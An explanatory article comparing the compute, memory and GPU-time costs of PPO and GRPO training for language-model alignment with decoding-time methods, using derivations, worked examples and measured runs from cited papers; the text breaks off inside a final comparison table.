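# The cost of PPO and GRPO training and the case for aligning language models at decoding time

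## The common goal of training-time and decoding-time alignment

Aligning a language model means changing how it answers so that people find the answers more helpful, honest and safe. Developers typically do this by training. They score answers the model writes and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Two reinforcement learning algorithms for this are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Decoding-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model while it writes. Many proponents of decoding-time methods say they avoid PPO-style training because it is expensive. In theory, both approaches aim at the same probability distribution, but they differ in when and how often they do the computation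 to approximate it.

### From predicted tokens to a reward model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the network reads the prompt and everything written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token, appends it and repeats the step until it draws a marker for the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

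$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. For a given prompt, the policy is a probability distribution over all possible answers, and alignment moves probability from some answers to others.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, describe how developers usually first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a huge body of unlabelled text. They then teach it to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, using the same prediction task on curated prompts with good answers. Both stages teach imitation, and Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, calls the likelihood of text largely orthogonal to helpfulness, honesty and safety. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,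 illustrate the gap with a misconception that half the population holds, which a model should know about without asserting it half the time.

A third stage uses comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices between pairs, assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r^*$ and that only the gap between two scores matters:

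$$p(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, people pick each one half the time. They pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is one point and 88% of the time when it is two points.

The *reward model* $r_\phi$ is a network that estimates these scores. Developers often build it from a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise

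$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If the network puts the preferred answer one point ahead, that pair contributes 0.31 to the loss; if it puts it one point behind, 1.31. Nothing in the loss fixes the absolute level. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing until there is another answer to the same prompt to compare it with.

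### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move would be to look for the policy with the highest average score. The standard objective subtracts a penalty from that score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, normally the model obtained by fine-tuning on demonstrations. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, in nats if the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.5$, moving one more nat improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than half a point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the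 penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Song's survey of training methods and Berdoz and colleagues' paper on decoding both start from this objective.

The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive while crediting earlier work. Take one prompt and write the KL term out, so that the quantity to maximise is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$, which is the same as the average of

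$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. So divide it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and call the result $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The remaining quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward and then rescaled.

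Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and only three answers are possible. The reference model gives "It depends" with probability 0.70, "Eight minutes" with 0.25, and "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one" with 0.05. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$ the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and multiplying the probabilities by them gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Their sum is $Z = 1.75$, and dividing each product by $Z$ gives the second row below.

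| | "It depends" | "Eight minutes" | "Six … ten …" | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy scores 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 on the objective. A policy that always gave the best answer would get a reward of 2 but have a KL divergence of 3 nats from the reference model, so it would score 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the reference model's score of 0.35.

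The worst answer is still the likeliest one at $\beta = 1$. That is no slip in the arithmetic, and Berdoz and colleagues derive the general condition:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model gives the poorer answer a high enough probability relative to the better one, the reward gap cannot offset the difference. For "Eight minutes" against "It depends", the sum is −1.03 + 1 = −0.03, just below zero. This can happen even with a perfect reward model, because "optimal" here means optimal for the penalised objective, which preserves some of the reference model's biases.

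### One distribution, two ways to approximate it

If we could compute $\pi^*$ directly, we would need neither training nor special decoding. The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens.

Training avoids computing the sum by adjusting the weights, over many sampled prompts and answers, until the model's distribution comes close to $\pi^*$. Ordinary sampling then draws from this approximation with one pass through the network per token and no longer needs the reward model. The approximation is imperfect because training stops after finitely many steps and the network has to generalize to prompts it never saw.

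Decoding-time methods leave $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ unchanged and approximate the tilted distribution separately for each prompt. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, describe this as a transformation that takes the base model's distribution and returns another. One of their examples, soft best-of-N, samples N answers from the reference model and picks one at random with weights $\exp(r/\beta)$, which approximately draws from $\pi^*$. The weights omit $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ because the sampling already accounts for it. Suppose four draws on the egg question return "It depends" three times and "Eight minutes" once. At $\beta = 1$, the method returns "Eight minutes" with probability 2.72/5.72, or 48%. It cannot return the best answer because that answer was never drawn, and four draws miss it 81% of the time. More draws reduce the error,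 but all of them must be repeated for the next prompt. Other methods apply the reward token by token as the answer is generated.

### PPO

Sampling a token is a discrete, non-differentiable step, so training cannot simply differentiate the objective. Policy-gradient methods instead sample answers, called *rollouts*, then raise the probability of tokens that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of the rest. The *advantage* $A_t$ measures how much better or worse than expected a token was. *RLHF* (Sharma, Mehta and Raina, 2025) defines it as the expected return after taking a particular action minus the average expected return from the same point.

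Plain policy gradients are fragile when the same rollouts serve for several updates. PPO is the remedy that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed, with simulated robots and Atari games as their test cases. It compares the current policy with the slightly older one that wrote the rollouts, through the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

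and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically around 0.2. Take a token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, a ratio of 1.3. If its advantage is +2, the unclipped term is 2.6 and the clipped one 2.4. The minimum is 2.4 however much further the ratio climbs, so there is nothing to gain from pushing the token up again. If its advantage is −2, the minimum is the unclipped −2.6, and the pull back down stays in force. On seven robotics tasks Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint at all, where zero is the score of a random policy. Those policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, so the numbers show why clipping exists and say little about its effect in a language model.

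The advantage comes from a *critic*, a second trained network $V$ that predicts the reward an unfinished answer will go on to earn. Its training minimises the squared error of these predictions. Each token then gets a one-step surprise,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If the critic expects 0.4 before a token and 0.9 after it, with no immediate reward and $\gamma = 1$, the surprise is +0.5. The advantage $A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$ adds up this and all later surprises, with a second setting $\lambda$ to fade out the distant ones.

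*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives PPO's reward at each token for language models as the reward model's score minus $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reward model usually scores only the last token, while the penalty applies to every token. Because an answer's probability is a product over tokens, the log-ratios in these penalties sum to the log-ratio for the whole answer, whose average is the KL divergence in the shared objective. Clipping limits how far each PPO update moves the policy from the previous one, while the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference model.

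### GRPO

The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train accurately. GRPO does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and uses the group itself as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the basic version, every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage. With four answers and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token of the good answer gets +1.73 and each token of the others gets −0.58. These values go into PPO's clipped formula. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, which keeps it from complicating the advantage. Groups tend to be large. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$.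 The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO because it computes each answer's advantage entirely relative to the other answers in the group.

Subtracting the mean suits a reward model trained on comparisons, since such a model can add an arbitrary constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt, and the subtraction removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, makes a group whose rewards differ by hundredths count as much as one whose rewards differ by whole points, which in effect gives each prompt its own $\beta$. When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

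Takakura and colleagues treat PPO and GRPO as approximations to one procedure, which repeatedly improves the penalised objective while staying near the current policy. But the common goal has limits. *DeepSeekMath* also tried an iterative variant that retrains the reward model and resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round. If the reward model had stayed fixed and each round had reached its optimum, $k$ rounds would have been equivalent to one round with $\beta/k$, a much weaker KL penalty than the nominal one. Work on mathematical reasoning often changes the reward too. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) scores answers with a rule-based checker and omits the KL term, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses right-or-wrong rewards and a $\beta$ that may be zero. With $\beta = 0$, the formula for $\pi^*$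 no longer applies, and any policy that always gives a top-scoring answer is optimal. The shared objective therefore describes alignment to human preferences much better than it describes training on mathematics with checkable answers.

### Counting operations

The usual unit for comparing the compute used by the two approaches is the arithmetic operation. A forward pass, in which the network reads or writes a token, involves one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Together, the two passes take about $6N$ operations per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a 500-token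 answer, a forward pass over the answer takes about 7 trillion operations, and one round of learning from it takes about 21 trillion.

Kaplan and colleagues, who popularised the rule, leave the embedding tables out of $N$ and ignore the compute used to look back over earlier tokens. By their formula, that omitted compute, as a share of $2N$, is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). At a width of 4,096, it adds 8% for a context of 4,096 tokens and doubles the total at about 49,000, so the rule works well for chat answers but badly for very long chains of reasoning. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that the approximation is also poor for small models with large vocabularies. The rule counts only arithmetic, so a comparison has to account for memory and idle hardware separately.

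## What PPO and GRPO training costs

By the counting rule above, training on an answer takes three times as many operations as generating it. A full PPO iteration takes more than that, because PPO needs three models besides the policy and also trains one of them.

### One PPO iteration

*REAL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) splits a PPO iteration into six calls on four models: the policy (which engineers usually call the actor), the reward model, the reference model and the critic. Its base setting is a batch of 512 prompts, with up to 2,048 tokens for each prompt and its answer combined.

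The iteration starts with actor generation, which takes one pass to read the prompt and another for every token of the answer.

In the next three calls, the reward model scores each finished answer, the reference model computes the token probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic makes its predictions. These calls generate no new text, so each model can process all of an answer's tokens in one pass. They can also run at the same time on different GPUs because none depends on another's output.

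The system computes the advantages from these results, and the last two calls train the actor and the critic. Mei and colleagues split the batch into eight mini-batches and update the weights after each one, so by the eighth, the actor differs slightly from the model that generated the answers. Clipping is meant to limit this difference. Training can't start until generation finishes, and the next iteration's generation has to wait for training because it needs the new weights.

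GRPO drops both calls on the critic, leaving four calls on three models. If a rule-based checker supplies the reward and there is no KL penalty, as in some work on mathematics, only actor generation and actor training remain.

### Memory for the models

A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes each in the usual 16-bit format. A trained model needs 16 bytes per parameter, by the accounting of Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*. Typically 2 of those bytes hold the weight and 2 its gradient (the direction and size of the change that training calls for). Another 4 hold a more precise master copy of the weight, and the last 8 hold two running averages that Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps for every weight. With 7 billion parameters in each model, the totals in gigabytes are:

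| | PPO | GRPO with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Actor (trained) | 112 | 112 |
| Critic (trained) | 112 | – |
| Reference model (frozen) | 14 | 14 |
| Reward model (frozen) | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 252 | 140 |

PPO needs at least four 80 GB GPUs just to hold the models, and GRPO needs two. Inference with the same policy takes 14 GB, which fits on one GPU.

These totals exclude the data that the models produce while they run. During generation, the actor stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. For the smallest model in the experiments of Mei and colleagues, with 32 layers and 8 sets of 128 stored keys and values per layer, this cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes per token. A full batch of 512 texts at 2,048 tokens would need 137 GB, nearly as much as all of GRPO's models together. Processing the batch in parts reduces the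 memory needed at once but loses some speed. Training also needs memory for the probabilities over the vocabulary, which Mei and colleagues put at about 250 GB for one batch with 128,000 possible tokens. They say this is why, even with 128 GPUs, they could train a 70-billion-parameter actor only with a 13-billion-parameter critic.

Li and colleagues ran PPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, dividing the actor and critic evenly among eight GPUs. This should have put 16 GB on each GPU, but they measured peak reserved memory of 32.4 GB per GPU, about double.

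Researchers complained about PPO's memory use before GRPO existed. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote that PPO needs over three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning, which put it out of reach for most practitioners. They estimated that training every weight of the 7-billion-parameter Llama with PPO would take about 220 GB, and did not attempt the run.

This estimate measures something different from the 252 GB above, so their rough agreement is not confirmation. Santacroce and colleagues scaled it up from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It is for each GPU in an eight-GPU machine and includes about 101 GB of intermediate results. Their software divided only the optimiser's data among the GPUs and kept a full set of weights and gradients on every one. At 5.5 bytes per parameter for each trained model, four 7-billion-parameter models take 105 GB on each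 GPU, close to the 112 GB in the estimate. Software that also divides the weights and gradients, as Li and colleagues used, removes most of that duplication, so the 2023 figure reflects the tools of its time as well as the algorithm.

### Operations per token

Two papers from 2026 count the arithmetic operations, but they count different things. Li and colleagues count 16 operations per parameter per token for a PPO step, excluding generation, which adds another 2. The 16 consist of 6 for updating the actor, 6 for updating the critic, 2 for the critic's predictions, and 2 for computing the probabilities the actor gave its own tokens before the update. Their count includes no reward model or reference model because they use a rule-based checker for the reward and apply no KL penalty.

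*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 10 floating-point operations per parameter per token for GRPO, including generation: 2 to generate the token, 6 for the update and 2 for the reference model. This excludes the computation of the outside model that supplied the reward. The figure also assumes that the actor's old probabilities come from the update's forward pass, which is exact when each batch gets only one update. The paper gives 12 if they are computed in a separate pass.

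To put both on one footing, suppose that each method uses a reward model, a KL penalty and a separate pass for the old probabilities, and that all the models are the same size:

| Operations per parameter per token | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2 | 2 |
| Reward model | 2 | 2 |
| Reference model | 2 | 2 |
| Actor's old probabilities | 2 | 2 |
| Critic's predictions | 2 | – |
| Actor's update | 6 | 6 |
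| Critic's update | 6 | – |
| Total | 22 | 14 |

So GRPO needs 36% fewer operations per token, but the saving depends heavily on the size of the critic. Mei and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter actor with a critic and reward model of 7 billion parameters each. At those sizes, PPO needs 13.0 operations per actor parameter and GRPO needs 12.2, a difference of only 6%.

The comparison also reverses per prompt, with GRPO taking more compute than PPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 500-token answers, one answer takes 77 trillion operations under PPO and 49 trillion under GRPO. PPO can learn from a single answer to a prompt because the critic supplies the baseline, but GRPO has to sample a group. Even a group of two takes more operations than PPO's single answer. A group of eight takes 392 trillion, about five times as many as PPO's single answer, and the 64 answers per question in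 *DeepSeekMath* would take about 41 times as many.

Neither unit is enough to determine which algorithm is cheaper overall. PPO users can also sample several answers per prompt, and Li and colleagues sampled eight. The total cost depends on how many answers each method needs before the policy is good enough, which operations per token don't measure.

### Two measured runs

Li and colleagues propose a way to avoid training the critic during reinforcement learning, and they ran ordinary PPO as a baseline. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on competition mathematics. Each step used 128 prompts with eight answers each, which made 1,024 rollouts and 3.87 million tokens. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, the median step took 582 seconds:

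| Part of the step | Seconds (median) | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 181 | 31% |
| Actor's old probabilities | 43 | 7% |
| Critic's predictions | 38 | 7% |
| Advantages and copying of weights | 6 | 1% |
| Actor's update | 160 | 27% |
| Critic's update | 151 | 26% |

The critic's update takes almost as long as the actor's, as expected from their equal counts of 6 operations. At this rate, 300 steps take 388 GPU-hours, or two days on the machine. Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $780.

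Latif and colleagues used GRPO to try to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight model tuned for reasoning, refuse harmful requests. Training ran for 300 iterations, each with eight prompts and eight answers per prompt, and the model generated 19,200 rollouts totaling 14.3 million tokens. At 10 operations per token for each of the model's 3.09 billion parameters, training took 4.4 × 10^17 operations. The logged steps took a total of 5.71 hours on eight reserved A100s, or 45.7 GPU-hours.

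| | PPO run | GRPO run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the policy | 4 billion | 3.09 billion |
| Rollouts | 307,200 | 19,200 |
| Tokens | 1.16 billion | 14.3 million |
| Operations, with generation | 8.4 × 10^19 | 4.4 × 10^17 |
| GPU-hours | 388 | 45.7 |
| Operations per GPU-second | 60 trillion | 2.7 trillion |

The last row is the number of operations divided by the GPU time. The PPO run did about 190 times as much arithmetic as the GRPO run in only 8.5 times the GPU-hours. An A100 has a rated peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The PPO run averaged 19% of that peak, and the GRPO run averaged less than 1%.

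A figure that low suggests the GPUs in the GRPO run were idle most of the time. Several parts of the set-up could have contributed. One GPU trained the policy and the other seven generated answers, so if the two phases took turns, some GPUs were always idle. Each iteration generated just 64 answers, about nine per generating GPU. After every update, the system copied the new weights to ordinary memory and loaded them into each of the seven generating GPUs. The rewards came from Claude Opus 4.8 through an outside service, and a harmful request needed two calls if the answer included visible reasoning. An average iteration took 68 seconds for about 48,000 tokens, but that total alone doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

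Latif and colleagues caution that reserved GPU-hours do not measure utilisation. The figure also doesn't establish how efficient GRPO is as an algorithm, since a larger batch and a reward model on the same machine could change it a great deal. It does show that an operation count can be a very poor predictor of GPU time. GRPO needs fewer operations per token, yet this run used roughly ten times as much GPU time per token as the PPO run, on a smaller model.

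### The generation bottleneck

Generation took under a third of the time in the PPO step, yet many papers describe it as the slowest part of reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025) found in *FastGRPO* that generation took 91% to 98% of GRPO's training time on several models and sets of mathematics problems. For one 7-billion-parameter model, generation took about 6 times as long as the weight update early in training and over 20 times as long later, when the model had learned to write longer answers.

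Some of this comes from how GPUs work. To write one token, a GPU has to fetch every weight from its memory. Each 16-bit weight is 2 bytes and is used in two operations for each answer in progress, so the GPU does about as many operations per byte fetched as there are answers in progress. Modern GPUs can do well over a hundred operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so with only a few answers in progress, their arithmetic units are mostly idle. A weight update avoids this problem because it processes thousands of finished tokens together.

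The effect is visible even in the PPO run of Li and colleagues, where generation made up 2 of 18 operations but took 31% of the time. Generation ran at about 21 trillion operations per second on each GPU, against 73 trillion for the actor's update. But Li and colleagues had 128 answers in progress per GPU at the start of each step, while Zhang and colleagues had 32.

The number of answers in progress also falls as they finish. Zhang and colleagues report that the longest answer in a batch is typically three to five times as long as the shortest, so near the end a GPU may be fetching all the weights to generate a single answer. Li and colleagues capped answers at 5,120 tokens during training, which cut off more than a quarter of them and limited how long the last ones could run.

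Zhang and colleagues' baseline slowed generation further by processing finished answers until the whole batch was done. Removing finished answers from the batch made generation 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. This explains little of the gap, because generation would still have taken around nine-tenths of the training time, based on their figures for the whole run.

Unlike GRPO, PPO also trains a critic, which lowers the share of each training step spent on generation. Without the critic's update, generation would have taken 42% of the step time in Li and colleagues' run. GRPO can spend time generating answers that lead to no update. On a moderately difficult set of problems, Zhang and colleagues discarded about 20% of the groups of answers because the answers in each group were all correct or all wrong.

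Software also affects the share of PPO time spent on generation, even when the algorithm, models and hardware stay the same. Mei and colleagues timed each PPO call for a 7-billion-parameter actor and critic on 16 H100 GPUs, using a standard way of dividing the work. Without CUDA graphs, which launch a recorded sequence of GPU operations together instead of one by one, generation took 104.6 of 183.0 seconds (57%). With them, it took 44.2 of 122.6 seconds (36%). All answers were the same length by design, so no time was lost waiting for longer ones to finish. Generation's share would probably be higher in real training.

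Generation's share of training time therefore depends on how many answers each GPU writes at once, how much the answers vary in length, and how good the generation software is. All three raise the share for GRPO on long reasoning problems with small batches, while PPO on capped answers with large batches has a lower share, so the 91% to 98% range doesn't apply to all reinforcement learning. Decoding-time methods face the same hardware limits because they work during generation.

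### Larger models and more GPUs

Both measured runs used small models and fit on a single machine. Timings from Mei and colleagues give some idea of how GPU time grows with model size. Their system automatically searches for a good way to divide each call among the GPUs. With its best plan, a PPO iteration took 64 seconds on 16 H100s (0.28 GPU-hours) when the actor and critic each had 7 billion parameters, and 383 seconds on 128 H100s (13.6 GPU-hours) when the actor had 70 billion and the critic 7 billion. At those rates, 300 iterations would take 85 GPU-hours with the smaller actor and about 4,100 with the larger.

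That is nearly 50 times as much for an actor ten times the size, partly because Mei and colleagues also increased the batch with the number of GPUs in their scaling experiments, from 512 answers at 16 GPUs to 4,096 at 128.

Efficient software also matters at this scale. An iteration for the 70-billion-parameter actor took 547 seconds with the standard division of work, instead of 383. In their tests, Mei and colleagues' system processed up to 3.58 times as much data per second as the open-source systems they compared it with. One research group could therefore pay several times as much as another for the same training on the same GPUs.

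More GPUs shorten training but can raise its cost. When Mei and colleagues added GPUs to a fixed training problem with a 7-billion-parameter actor, speed grew more slowly than the number of GPUs. Generation is again the cause, because a system can divide 512 answers among more machines but must still write each answer one token at a time.

### What GPU-hours leave out

The 388 GPU-hours in the PPO run cover only the last stage of training. A critic that starts with random predictions is useless as a baseline, so Li and colleagues began the run with a critic already trained in 800 earlier PPO steps. Those steps took 901 GPU-hours of training and 38 of validation, and they also produced the run's starting policy. Including them brings the total to about 1,330 GPU-hours.

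The earlier steps also brought most of the improvement. Average accuracy on four test sets rose from 35.5% to 40.0% in the earlier stage, then to 41.8% in the measured run. Li and colleagues say they did not try larger models or other tasks because such runs are expensive.

Failed runs add to the cost of training. Before they settled on a recipe, Li and colleagues ran PPO and variants of their own method in the usual way, with several updates on each batch of rollouts. Of the 29 such runs that lasted at least 60 steps, 23 failed, and no configuration trained reliably. In some failed runs the policy's choice of tokens became almost deterministic, and in others it grew steadily more random. With a single update per batch, 8 of 45 runs failed, but none of the seven that used ordinary PPO did. The runs also differed in other ways, such as the starting model and the reward, so the number of updates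 may not explain the whole difference.

Li and colleagues got stable training by using each batch of rollouts for only one update. The policy being trained is then still exactly the one that wrote the answers, so the probability ratio is always 1 and clipping never takes effect. However, every update in their final recipe needs a fresh batch, whereas reusing rollouts would spread the compute needed to generate them over several updates.

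Santacroce and colleagues had similar trouble in 2023 with versions of PPO that save resources by training only a small set of added weights. They describe PPO's performance as highly inconsistent. On questions from the Stack Exchange websites, two of their three versions learned to repeat their own answers, and several further attempts did not fix this. One version needed many attempts before they found settings that worked, and a figure for seconds per answer doesn't include this effort.

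GRPO has no critic that can fail, but it also needs tuning. Latif and colleagues tried exploratory configurations with 30 to 800 training prompts and did not get the result they wanted, so they built a set of 1,000 by having the model answer 1,067 harmful requests and having Claude grade the answers. The run they finally reported took 45.7 GPU-hours. It lowered the share of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 15.2%, which is well within the statistical uncertainty, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%. They could not determine the fees for the outside judge, which scored all 19,200 rollouts, so the full cost of the run is unknown.

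Aligning a model to human preferences also requires collecting comparisons and training a reward model on them. This can be expensive, because people have to read and judge the answers. A decoding-time method that relies on the same reward model needs the same comparisons, so this cost is not specific to PPO or GRPO.

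## The case for leaving the weights frozen

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (ICLR 2024) argue that PPO training is unstable and costly, and that developers have to repeat it whenever they change the reward model. Their alternative, *ARGS*, adds a weighted reward score to the model's own score for each candidate token, so a new reward model takes effect with the next answer. They expect this to help institutions that want to adapt a large model but cannot train one.

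Total cost is only part of the case for leaving the weights frozen. A hospital that revises its safety rules every month, or a laboratory with a single GPU, might prefer a frozen model even if it used more compute over a year.

### Guided decoding before GRPO

Researchers were steering frozen models before they complained about PPO. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a language model with 345 million parameters to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion, towards a chosen sentiment or topic and away from toxic text. The paper presented this as a less computationally demanding alternative to fine-tuning the large model directly, and cited a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues on fine-tuning language models from human preferences. The wish to avoid the computation of fine-tuning therefore predates the widespread use of such training. However, *GeDi* measured its savings against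 another decoding method, PPLM, which runs several rounds of gradient computation for every token. PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token, GeDi 0.095 and ordinary generation 0.060.

Two more methods followed in the spring of 2021. Yang and Klein (2021) stressed that their method, *FUDGE*, needs access only to the model's output scores for the next token. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), who introduced *DExperts*, argued that fine-tuning was becoming computationally infeasible for most researchers as models grew. These early methods steered text towards attributes such as formality, positive sentiment or the absence of toxicity, and none used a reward model trained on human comparisons.

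Best-of-N has a different origin. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) credits it to a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues and to WebGPT, a 2021 system that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Khanov and colleagues list both as examples of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the pipeline of human comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning. Best-of-N thus came from RLHF research, where people already had a reward model and could also use it to pick among samples, rather than from objections to PPO.

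In 2023, researchers began using reward models to guide decoding token by token. Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, trained a network to predict the reward of unfinished answers. Deng and Raffel published a related method, which Khanov and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own, *ARGS*. GRPO's cost cannot have prompted this work, because *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, and *ARGS* neither mentions it nor cites anything later than 2023. Khanov and colleagues give PPO's cost as a motivation for *ARGS*, while the papers from 2020 and 2021 responded to the cost of fine-tuning in general.

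### The reasons that later papers give

Papers making this argument were slow to include GRPO. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects to the cost of PPO and of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or rollouts. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, October 2025) calls RLHF and DPO computationally intensive. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, June 2026) makes the same complaint about supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) makes it about RLHF and DPO.

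In September 2026, Hosseini and colleagues wrote that both PPO and GRPO need many samples and often make training unstable. That was about two and a half years after *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, although another paper may well have made the point sooner. They support the claim only by citing the original PPO and GRPO papers. GRPO's large groups fit the claim about samples, but the claim about instability needs separate evidence.

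The table compares the reasons these six papers give for avoiding training. A dash means only that the paper does not give that reason in its explanation.

| | Training to avoid | Cost | Instability | Changing rewards or requirements | No access to weights | Different users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanov and colleagues, 2024 | PPO | yes | yes | yes | – | in passing |
| Rashid and colleagues, 2025 | PPO, DPO | yes | – | yes | – | – |
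| Quamar and colleagues, 2025 | RLHF, DPO | yes | – | partly | – | – |
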